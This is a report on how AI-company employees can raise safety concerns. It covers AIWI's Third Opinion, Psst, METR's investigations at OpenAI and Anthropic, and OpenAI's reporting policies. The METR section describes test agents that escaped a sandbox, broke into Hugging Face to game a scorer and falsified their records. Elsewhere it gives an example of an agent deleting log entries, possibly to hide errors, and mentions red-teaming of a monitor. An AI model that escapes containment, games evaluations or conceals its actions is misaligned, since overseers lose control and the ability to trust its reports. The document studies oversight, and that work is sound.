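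AIWI's staff then arrange an anonymous call, with the camera off and no real names, to refine the question and discuss who should answer it. AIWI recruits experts for each question instead of keeping a standing panel. The employee can suggest people, which makes sense because she often knows her field better than AIWI does. She doesn't have to name her employer, but she has to say what type of organisation it is so that AIWI can look for experts with no meaningful involvement in it.

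Experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. They must not tell anyone about the question, the answers or Third Opinion's part in the exchange. But they may let the question inform their own research, because a suitable expert was probably already working on the subject and could not realistically promise to stop. They should never advise an employee to break a contract.

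AIWI passes the answers back and relays any follow-up questions. Gathering answers can take "multiple weeks", though AIWI says it can try to go faster. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or sooner if the employee asks. If she wants to keep the advice, she has to save it herself, but a saved copy could reveal that she asked. It is safer to write down the useful part, such as a list of tests to run, in her own words.

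### Asking for the rule instead of the verdict

AIWI's guide illustrates the method with Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs. Omega does not publish its evaluations, the tests of what its models can do. Tom thinks this may be inadequate for a company of Omega's size, but he isn't sure whether he is overreacting. He also doesn't want outsiders to learn about the practice.

He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" This wording suggests that his lab doesn't, and few companies build models of this kind. It is also a poor question, because an expert who knows nothing about the lab can say little more than yes or no. On the call, Tom and the staff replace it with three questions:

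- What should a lab consider when it decides whether to publish its evaluations?
- Under which circumstances should it publish them, and under which should it not?
- What have leading labs publicly done?

Someone at a lab that publishes everything could ask the same questions, so the questions reveal nothing about Omega. Tom suggests two researchers, AIWI adds a third, and all of them answer over the next three weeks. Suppose they say that publishing matters most when a company makes public claims about a model's safety, and that the company should hold back results that would teach people to misuse the model. Tom knows what Omega has claimed and what its evaluations contain, so he can apply this advice himself and argue for a change inside the company.

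The same approach works for many concerns. An employee can ask which signs would warrant immediate escalation, what would fall far below standard practice, or what circumstances would make a behaviour more or less worrying. She can also tell the expert what to leave out, so that the answer does not repeat what she already knows.

Before sending the question, she should consider whether a knowledgeable member of her own team could work out who wrote it. If so, she needs to change it. Imagining a stranger reading it would be too easy a test, because a stranger would not recognise the project.

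### An example about a model's behaviour

Tom's question is about company policy, which experts can discuss without seeing a model. A concern about behaviour is harder to put in general terms. Suppose an engineer called Ruth is testing an unreleased AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, and in 4 of 60 runs it deletes entries from the log of its actions. Ruth fears that it is hiding something. Her first draft reads:

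> In 4 of 60 runs last week, Kestrel deleted entries from its action log just before the second agent reviewed it. Our safety lead says it is only tidying up. Is he right?

Almost every phrase in this draft gives something away.

| Unsafe wording | What it reveals | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "4 of 60 runs last week" | A test result that few people have seen | "sometimes" |
| "Kestrel" | The company and the unreleased model | "an AI agent" |
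| "just before the second agent reviewed it" | Part of the system's design | Leave it out |
| "Our safety lead says" | An internal discussion and who took part | "How could a developer tell?" |

A safer version would be:

> How worrying is it if an AI agent sometimes removes entries from its own activity log? What would make this more or less worrying? How could a developer tell tidying up from concealment?

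An expert on AI agents could give a useful answer to this question. The deletions may have a harmless explanation, such as an instruction to keep files short. Concealment becomes more likely if the deleted entries mostly record errors or forbidden actions, or if the deletions stop once the agent learns that a second copy of the log exists. Ruth can check both at work without showing the log to outsiders.

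For example, she might find that 5% of all entries record errors but that 6 of the 12 deleted ones do. If the agent deleted entries at random, the chance that at least 6 of the 12 would record errors is about 1 in 90,000. This would rule out random tidying but not prove concealment. Error messages are often long, and an agent trying to shorten a file might remove the longest entries first. Ruth could check whether it also deleted long entries that recorded nothing wrong.

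The expert cannot say whether this agent was hiding anything, whether 4 in 60 is its usual rate, or whether the safety lead investigated properly. So if Ruth later tells colleagues that an outside expert considers the agent deceptive, she will be claiming more than the expert could know.

### What the expert loses when the details go

Weill Cornell Medical College's *Terms & Conditions* for its second-opinion programme on brain and spine conditions warns patients that an opinion based only on images and records is limited to what those files contain and cannot replace an in-person examination. An expert working through Third Opinion has even less to go on, because they don't see any files.

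Ruth may also leave out the most important fact because she does not know that it matters. A user who reported the idle-session bug in Anthropic's coding assistant, for example, would have had little reason to mention the idle time. In Ruth's case, the deletions might come from the software around the model rather than the model itself, which an expert with access to the system would probably check early.

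Follow-up questions help, but the best ones are often about the facts Ruth cannot reveal. If the expert asks whether the deleted entries recorded errors, Ruth can ask what the expert would conclude in each case. This works well for one or two facts, but five yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations, and no expert will want to answer for all of them.

Each true detail also makes it easier to work out who is asking. The podcast host Nathan Labenz guessed that only hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people worldwide are in a position to spot critical problems in advanced AI. Suppose there are 2,000, and a quarter of them work on agents. If a fifth of those test agents on long tasks, and one in 20 of the testers has seen an agent delete its log, only five people could have written a question that included all these details. These fractions are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The rarest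 detail narrows the group the most, and it is often the one the expert most needs.

An unusual question can therefore be risky even if it contains no names. Ruth's question will not stand out if published research already describes agents that alter their logs. But if her team is the first to see this, almost any honest description of it may identify her, and Third Opinion is a poor choice.

The risk becomes serious if the question reaches her employer, perhaps through a careless expert. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and gave it news articles to identify employees with access to the leaked information. The report relied mainly on one anonymous source, but any company with searchable records could use a similar method to try to trace a question to the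 employee who asked it.

Writing style can also identify an author. AIWI advises people to rewrite their question with an AI model that runs on their own computer. If Ruth used an online chatbot instead, she would be sending her draft to an AI company, possibly her own employer. The employment lawyer Dave Jochnowitz warns in *Whistleblowers & AI*, a newsletter from the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, that people who enter sensitive information into AI tools put themselves at legal risk.

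Ruth should be as careful on the refining call as in her written question, and decide beforehand which facts she will not mention. She could easily mention the agent's name while explaining what she means, and AIWI's staff are not authorised to hear it. AIWI does not offer the legal privilege that protects a conversation with a lawyer, and a court might order it to hand over messages it has not yet deleted.

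Keeping the employer's name secret also makes it harder to find independent experts. AIWI can't rule out that an expert advises Ruth's company if it doesn't know which company that is. By default she doesn't learn who the experts are, but she can refuse to send her question to anyone whose name she doesn't know. She should usually refuse, because she is the only person in the exchange who can spot a conflict of interest.

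AIWI acknowledges that it may not find an expert, that the expert may be wrong, and that the employee may not stay anonymous. It also cannot stop an employer from objecting to outside contact, as some of the researchers fired by OpenAI say the company did.

### No published results

AIWI was still offering Third Opinion on its home page in July 2026. It does not appear to have published how many people have used the service, how often it found an expert, how long answers took or whether they proved right, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

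The available praise comes from two people who know what it is like to have a concern at an AI company, so it is good evidence that people need the service, but not that it gives good answers. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said in the launch announcement that OAISIS was "the kind of resource that can help lab employees", but the service had only just opened. Labenz said he would have liked such support when he was testing GPT-4, and he has since given AIWI money and volunteered for it.

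Few people may have heard of Third Opinion. More than 90% of respondents to AIWI's survey could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, according to Labenz. Awareness may be even lower among AI staff outside AIWI's network.

AIWI could delete every conversation and still publish, without endangering anyone, how many questions it receives each year, the share that reach an expert and the typical waiting time. If only a few people use the service, it should avoid breaking these figures down by month or subject, since this could help an employer identify them. AIWI asks AI companies for similar evidence about their reporting channels, including response times and user satisfaction.

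### Choosing between an expert and a lawyer

A technical expert can tell Ruth whether deleted log entries are a bad sign, but not whether she may show anyone the log. She can ask a lawyer that, though the lawyer will usually know nothing about log entries. Whom she consults first matters because she cannot take back a disclosure.

The Signals Network advises people to seek legal counsel as early as possible, even if they plan to stay anonymous. This is sound advice for anyone who has already copied documents or expects to lose their job, though the group has an interest in giving it because it helps whistleblowers find lawyers. The advice is less convincing for Tom, who only wants to know what other labs do. A lawyer could not tell him whether Omega's practice is unusual, and he can ask about it without revealing anything.

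Psst, a nonprofit with its own legal team, is useful when the details are too important to leave out. According to TIME, it opened an encrypted online deposit box called the Safe in January 2025 for people in technology and government. Psst accepts non-public information from people who are not sure whether their concern is valid. Its lawyers treat the conversations as legally privileged. They aim to arrange a meeting within five days, while an answer through Third Opinion takes several weeks. The first consultation is free. People can remain anonymous, but they must give the lawyers a way to reach them.

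AIWI's guide to Psst, *Psst.org*, tells people to describe their concern in the first message but not to attach documents. Psst decides case by case whether to cover further costs, such as court fees and living expenses.

A depositor can also ask Psst's lawyers to make contact only if someone else at the same organisation reports something similar. The lawyers then speak to each person separately, and neither learns who the other is unless they choose to. A match would not show what the deletions mean, but it could help Ruth if a colleague on another team had seen the same ones, because two independent observations are stronger evidence than one.

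Unlike AIWI, Psst has published some figures. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, co-founder Jennifer Gibson says Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year. Fifty-five employees used the Safe, and the lawyers found at least one match. With so few deposits, someone who waits for a match may wait a long time. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer straight away, but people who contact an organisation run by lawyers are probably more likely than others to want one.

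Psst is also more closely connected with disclosure. If a client chooses, Psst's staff can help them make a submission to a regulator, talk to Congress or meet a journalist. Third Opinion is only meant to help people judge their concern, which may suit someone who would be relieved to learn that nothing is wrong.

| Situation | Sensible first step |
|---|---|
| The question is so common that it reveals nothing | Read published work or ask an expert directly |
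| The employee can ask in general terms but fears being seen to ask | Third Opinion |
| The question makes no sense without confidential details | A lawyer |
| The employee has copied files or expects to be fired | A lawyer, at once |
| The employee has one piece of evidence and suspects that colleagues have more | Psst |
| The company will release the model in a few days | The company's reporting channel, with urgent legal advice if needed |

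If the experts' general answers leave Ruth worried, AIWI offers to find her a lawyer and, where the law permits, to introduce the same experts to that lawyer. The experts might then be able to study the log itself, if her confidentiality agreement and local law allow it.

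## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An outside evaluator authorised by the company can see the log, the model and the company's name, none of which are shown to an expert who answers a question through Third Opinion. In return, the company usually has a say in what the evaluator investigates, which records it gets and what it can publish. In 2026 the nonprofit METR worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, on very different terms.

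### Six days in OpenAI's offices

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one.

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to OpenAI along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They write in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they expected to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself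 had contributed to the behaviour.

The extra days greatly improved the evidence.

| Visit | Records available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full messages | Much more, but most of the activity behind the attack was missing |
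| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A fairly complete account, with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |

METR discovered the gap by taking a random sample of the agents' messages and trying to find the writer of each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI found the writers of six with a more detailed search, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of this activity. Without such a check, the investigators could have mistaken that part of the attack for all of it.

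OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could miss agents that planned the attack or encouraged others. For the third visit, it ran a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.

METR had been willing to continue with the smaller set as long as its report described what was missing. OpenAI accepted this at first, saying collecting more would take substantial time. OpenAI provided the larger set after METR's second draft noted the gap. It may just have needed the time, but METR's freedom to publish the limitation probably helped METR get the larger set.

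### What the investigators could not check

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not run new experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign of redactions. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own records. METR found only obvious examples but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

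There was also too much for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If each transcript had only a million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours per transcript and more than 40 working years for all 1,300. So METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

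METR acknowledges that its AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have caught them. Having a competitor's model reread a sample would have been a useful check, but it could have exposed OpenAI's secrets to that competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own computers could have done the check without this risk.

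These limits help explain why METR called the investigation brief. METR had estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would also cover how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, which METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out.

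### How OpenAI's account compares

OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August. OpenAI used METR's work in its analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent, but METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Both organizations attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents inferred it might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, though neither OpenAI nor the test's developers had meant them to be.

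Both explanations can be true, since different agents had different reasons, but they call for different fixes. If the agents were looking for answers, the company could hide the answers better. If they were trying to fool the scorer, the company would also need to remove the impossible tasks and find out why agents cheated instead of reporting that they were stuck.

OpenAI's report also covers something METR agreed not to assess, which is how the company responded to earlier warnings. OpenAI gives this sequence:

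- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the hacking tests. The on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took it offline and added restrictions.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. The events that led to the attack began the next day.
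- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The most important question about how the company handled internal concerns is what happened to the team's observation in May. In its account of that day, OpenAI does not say whether the team reported the observation or who received it. It says only that in early July the importance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

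In the November lawsuit over the attack, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs. No court has tested this allegation. In August, OpenAI had written that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. OpenAI thereby conceded that it missed signals, but not that it knowingly ignored them. Messages between the team, the responders and their managers could show whether it did. METR could only ask for such records, but a court can order a company to produce them.

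### OpenAI's control over the published findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, details about transcript length, and some information about technical failures the agents had studied.

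To help readers judge what was missing, METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but METR would damage its reputation if it turned out to be false.

OpenAI also gave feedback that led METR to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledged knowing that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. METR did not take payment for the work, so this pressure came from its need for future access and would have existed even if OpenAI had removed nothing.

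On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States without needing an airline's permission. The criticism of the terms is fair, but METR still published an embarrassing account six weeks after the attack, and it explained the agents' motives differently than OpenAI did. METR's limited investigation was much more useful than none, though not a substitute for one that OpenAI could not restrict.

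### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

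On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

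METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three planned levels.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluator can dispute redactions |
| Third, METR | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

The agreement builds on METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research, it received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR (2026), a review of another Anthropic report, it publicly assessed whether the company's reasons for its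 redactions were sound. The agreement now lets METR's staff investigate for themselves instead of only commenting on Anthropic's documents. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

OpenAI has also let evaluators work inside the company again. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. These exercises are useful because they show a company that relies on monitoring how its agents could avoid it. But they are narrower than the Anthropic agreement, which also lets METR assess the company's practices. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations cover more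 of its safety work.

### What the safeguards against leaks cost

Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors or reveal them in a report. Each safeguard against such leaks also limits what evaluators can learn or tell the public.

| Safeguard | How it reduces leaks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only named people, on company equipment | The company knows who has had access and can withdraw it | Evaluators lose access to the evidence when they leave |
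| Exclude categories such as architecture | Evaluators cannot leak what they never see | They may miss the cause of a risk |
| Have company staff watch evaluators work | Staff can stop an improper disclosure | Employees cannot speak to evaluators privately |
| Bar evaluators from working at two companies at once | Secrets are less likely to reach a competitor | Few experts are available, and comparison is harder |
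| Redact agreed categories before publication | The company can remove a secret the evaluator missed | Readers cannot check the missing evidence |
| Require approval of the whole report | The company can stop any disclosure | It can also stop an embarrassing finding |

Measures to watch evaluators and bar them from working at two companies at once were under discussion in October, according to Reuters, but neither company has confirmed adopting them. The ban would be awkward if it covered whole organisations, because METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If the ban covered only individuals, METR could send different people to each company and keep their confidential notes separate.

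METR's staff wrote part of the report outside OpenAI's offices, where they could no longer consult the evidence. They had not recorded which agent produced one quotation, and they could not confirm whether an agent in another episode had carried out its plan. Evaluators should be able to return to the original records to check their drafts before publication.

Requiring company approval reduces evaluators' independence the most. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in three of every ten reviews, and the company blocks two of those reports. The public sees eight reports, only one of which describes a serious problem, so serious problems seem to occur in about 12% of reviews instead of 30%, even if every published report is accurate. Anthropic says it needs approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. That may be reasonable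 for a first review if the company also announces every review it begins, so that the public can at least notice when no report appears.

Redaction is less restrictive, but even narrow redaction categories can cover important evidence, such as the details of a design that makes a model harder to monitor. METR can say publicly that a redaction matters, but readers can't judge the dispute without seeing the text. A second evaluator trusted by both METR and the company could read the passage and say only whether the redaction fits the agreed category.

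The company also depends on the evaluator's security. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its researchers can see transcripts only from models they are authorised to access. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Keeping the most sensitive records on the company's equipment reduces this risk without giving the company any control over the evaluator's conclusions.

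Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators and could avoid those that have criticised them. Anthropic's evaluators must be independent and cannot, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This removes one motive for a favourable report, but evaluators may still want to be invited back. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection from reprisals for evaluators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

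### Whether an employee can take a worry to an evaluator

Anthropic employees can apparently take many worries directly to METR. The company encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the risk of AI systems acting against people's intentions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer who saw an agent delete entries from its log could therefore probably show METR the log itself, without first turning her question into a general one. METR could then look for the same behaviour in other tests. If many employees talk to METR, doing so would not single her out.

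She would have more difficulty raising a worry about one of the excluded subjects. The researchers OpenAI dismissed were worried about a kind of model design whose details would be off limits at Anthropic. An employee could still ask METR to measure how much of a model's reasoning people can read, since she wouldn't have to describe the design. Allegations of misconduct may be harder to pursue. If the company's lawyers have investigated one, their findings may be legally privileged, in which case METR would not see them.

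METR's staff know a great deal about AI agents, but an engineer who needs a virologist would do better with SecureBio. But SecureBio is reviewing only one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. The terms reported so far include nothing about whether an employee can bring it her own question.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive because Apollo must involve the company before having any substantive conversation with staff who are not pre-approved. After the autumn dismissals, a cautious employee would also want written permission before talking to an evaluator.

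Even at Anthropic, telling METR about a concern is different from reporting it through the company's own channel. METR has its own priorities and only six people at Anthropic. The announced terms do not oblige it to investigate every concern, tell the employee the result or keep her name from the company. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff, but Reuters did not report whether Anthropic had agreed. An employee should ask METR about confidentiality before she describes her concern, and should also report it internally if she wants the company to have a duty to answer.

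She would also have no control over what METR published. METR could leave her concern out because it found nothing, ran out of time, or had evidence that fell into an excluded category, and she might not learn which. A company could fix much of this with a short written policy naming the evaluators any employee may approach and stating whether managers will learn of the conversation. The policy should also let the evaluator tell the employee whether it examined her concern and what it found.

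## OpenAI's procedure for AI safety concerns and how other companies compare

When an employee reports a concern internally, the company's procedure determines who looks at it, what question they try to answer and what they tell her. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer known to have published a general policy on handling such concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers misconduct and the safety of the company's technology. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced this version, which Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) still cited in October.

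OpenAI's first *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published it a few months after insiders complained that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI already handled different kinds of concerns differently at that time, and the 13-page 2026 version explains the differences.

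### Two tracks

OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of a safety policy. It reviews "AI Safety Concerns", which include unsafe model behaviour, gaps in testing and weak protection against misuse.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with sufficient information? |
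| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Not specified |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and the outcome as far as privacy and law allow | Notice that the review has ended |
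| Possible results | Discipline, or changes to policies | Leave the decision alone, or escalate it |

Suppose Ruth, the engineer whose AI agent deleted entries from its log in 4 of 60 test runs, worked at OpenAI. If she reported that a manager had knowingly hidden the deletions, an investigator would gather the records, interview the people involved and try to determine whether the manager broke a rule. If she reported only the deletions, the compliance team would ask experts whether someone with the authority to decide had considered them. The team could then escalate the matter to senior leadership, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but nobody would be required to repeat the 60 test runs.

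OpenAI writes that its safety review is "not considered a formal investigation in nature" and that the goal is to help the company make the best safety decisions. The review examines how OpenAI made a decision and does not have to determine whether the employee is right about the model.

A finding that the process was sound is therefore weak evidence against the concern. Suppose one in five safety concerns is right about the model, and reviewers find the process sound in 90% of cases where the concern is wrong and 70% of cases where it is right. Such a finding would then lower the chance that the concern is right only from 20% to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the drop will be small whenever competent people following a sound process often make mistaken decisions. If the company then told Ruth that her concern was unsupported, it would be claiming something the reviewers had not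 examined.

### Why OpenAI reviews the decision

OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary work discussions, because evaluating them "can be a high context endeavor". This is often true. A colleague on Ruth's project might know that the agent's instructions tell it to keep files short, while a compliance officer could take a week to find that out. Many safety concerns are also disagreements over policy, which an investigator cannot settle by collecting documents. A formal investigation can make colleagues feel like suspects, and some people would rather say nothing than start one.

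Asking whether a concern reached the right people would also prevent a common failure. At Microsoft, the security team closed Shane Jones's first case as outside its responsibilities, and by his account the Office of Responsible AI did not pass reports to the product team. A reviewer would have caught both problems by asking whether anyone responsible for the product had seen his reports, without knowing anything about image models.

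The review also lets an employee take a concern past an unhelpful manager, potentially as far as a board committee. These senior bodies can presumably order a test. A company also has to be able to close a disagreement at some point, since otherwise a launch could be delayed for as long as anyone objected. OpenAI warns staff that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction.

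### What a sound process can miss

However, Ruth's concern is partly a factual question about whether the agent deletes entries to hide its errors, and even a long discussion among senior people may not answer it.

OpenAI's policy does not specify how strictly reviewers should interpret "sufficient information". The people who approved the flattering version of GPT-4o knew about the testers' doubts and had many good results, so they were well informed on a loose reading but not on a strict one, because nobody had measured the flattery. The safety track would be much stronger, without becoming a formal investigation, if the policy required reviewers to check whether anyone had tested the specific claim and to send the matter back if nobody had.

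In a more recent case, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 2026). They worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

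The Times saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and nobody has shown that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attack. Still, top executives had read the warning and presumably had the authority to decide, so a reviewer who checked only those two things could have approved their decision. To check the claim itself, a reviewer could have had an agent deliberately break a rule during a test and seen whether anyone noticed.

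The people who know the most about a decision may be the ones who made it. If the compliance team asks Ruth's safety lead whether the deletions matter, it will get the same answer Ruth did. OpenAI promises a conflict-of-interest check for misconduct reports but does not mention one for safety concerns, where the choice of expert may decide the result.

### Which track a report belongs on

Some reports could go on either track. OpenAI counts "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its published rules for testing and managing dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test usually cannot tell whether the omission was intentional. Finding out may require the kind of interviews that OpenAI promises only on the misconduct track.

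The misconduct track also has deadlines, which gives employees a reason to describe a safety problem as an offence. US whistleblower law creates a similar incentive. It is better to make two separate claims in the same report, for example "the agent deletes entries from its log" and "the release report leaves this out, and I do not know why". The second claim does not need to accuse anyone, because OpenAI invites staff to report behaviour even if they are unsure whether it is misconduct.

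### What the policy means for outside contact

OpenAI tells staff that they can always report a concern to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, without telling the company first. This permission does not cover outside experts such as professors. OpenAI gives employees no procedure for asking an expert's opinion, and it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct.

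The same list includes "using non-approved communication channels". Some of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had used Signal without the company's approval. The policy shows that OpenAI had warned staff months earlier, at least in general terms, that using an unapproved channel could be misconduct. This supports the company's claim, in the dispute over the firings, that it had written rules. But the policy does not name Signal or list the approved channels, and one of its two references to unapproved channels appears beside the duty to keep records for lawsuits. A careful reader could have known about the rule and still been unsure whether a message to an outside researcher broke it.

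### A newer route for misbehaving models

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced another procedure, which does examine what a model did. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee may flag an incident. Investigators then assess what happened, what is still unknown, whether the incident affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it.

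OpenAI sorts incidents by how much work they need. It aims to publish those that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

OpenAI published six reports with the announcement. One describes a test of whether a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the incident to October 2025. The public learned of it 11 months later, which shows why deadlines are useful. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe single instances and do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

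This route suits Ruth much better than the January policy does. An agent that deletes its own records may be concealing something, and OpenAI's investigators would at least have to ask what happened. But senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged incident needs further investigation, and OpenAI has announced deadlines for telling the public but not for answering the employee. The framework also requires an incident to start the process. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring had no misbehaving model to report at that point, so their concern would still have fallen under the older procedure.

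### AIWI's assessment

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the January policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. AIWI, the nonprofit behind Third Opinion, had made 13 recommendations after reviewing the 2024 version. It found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI also welcomed the bigger role for the compliance team, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines.

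AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, and it discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leaders before the new version came out, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy. This gives AIWI reasons both to keep asking for more and to present the changes as progress, so it is not a neutral judge. Transformer reported that one company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

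Its praise for the deadlines seems too generous when applied to safety concerns. OpenAI sets the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update for misconduct reports, but has no equivalent deadlines for safety concerns. An engineer who reports a dangerous model may therefore wait longer for a reply than one who reports misconduct.

The gaps AIWI identified are easier to confirm, because anyone can look for the missing text:

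- **Appeals.** OpenAI does not explain how an employee can challenge an outcome or take a concern directly to the board's safety committee. Nuclear regulation, by contrast, has formal procedures for disputed concerns.
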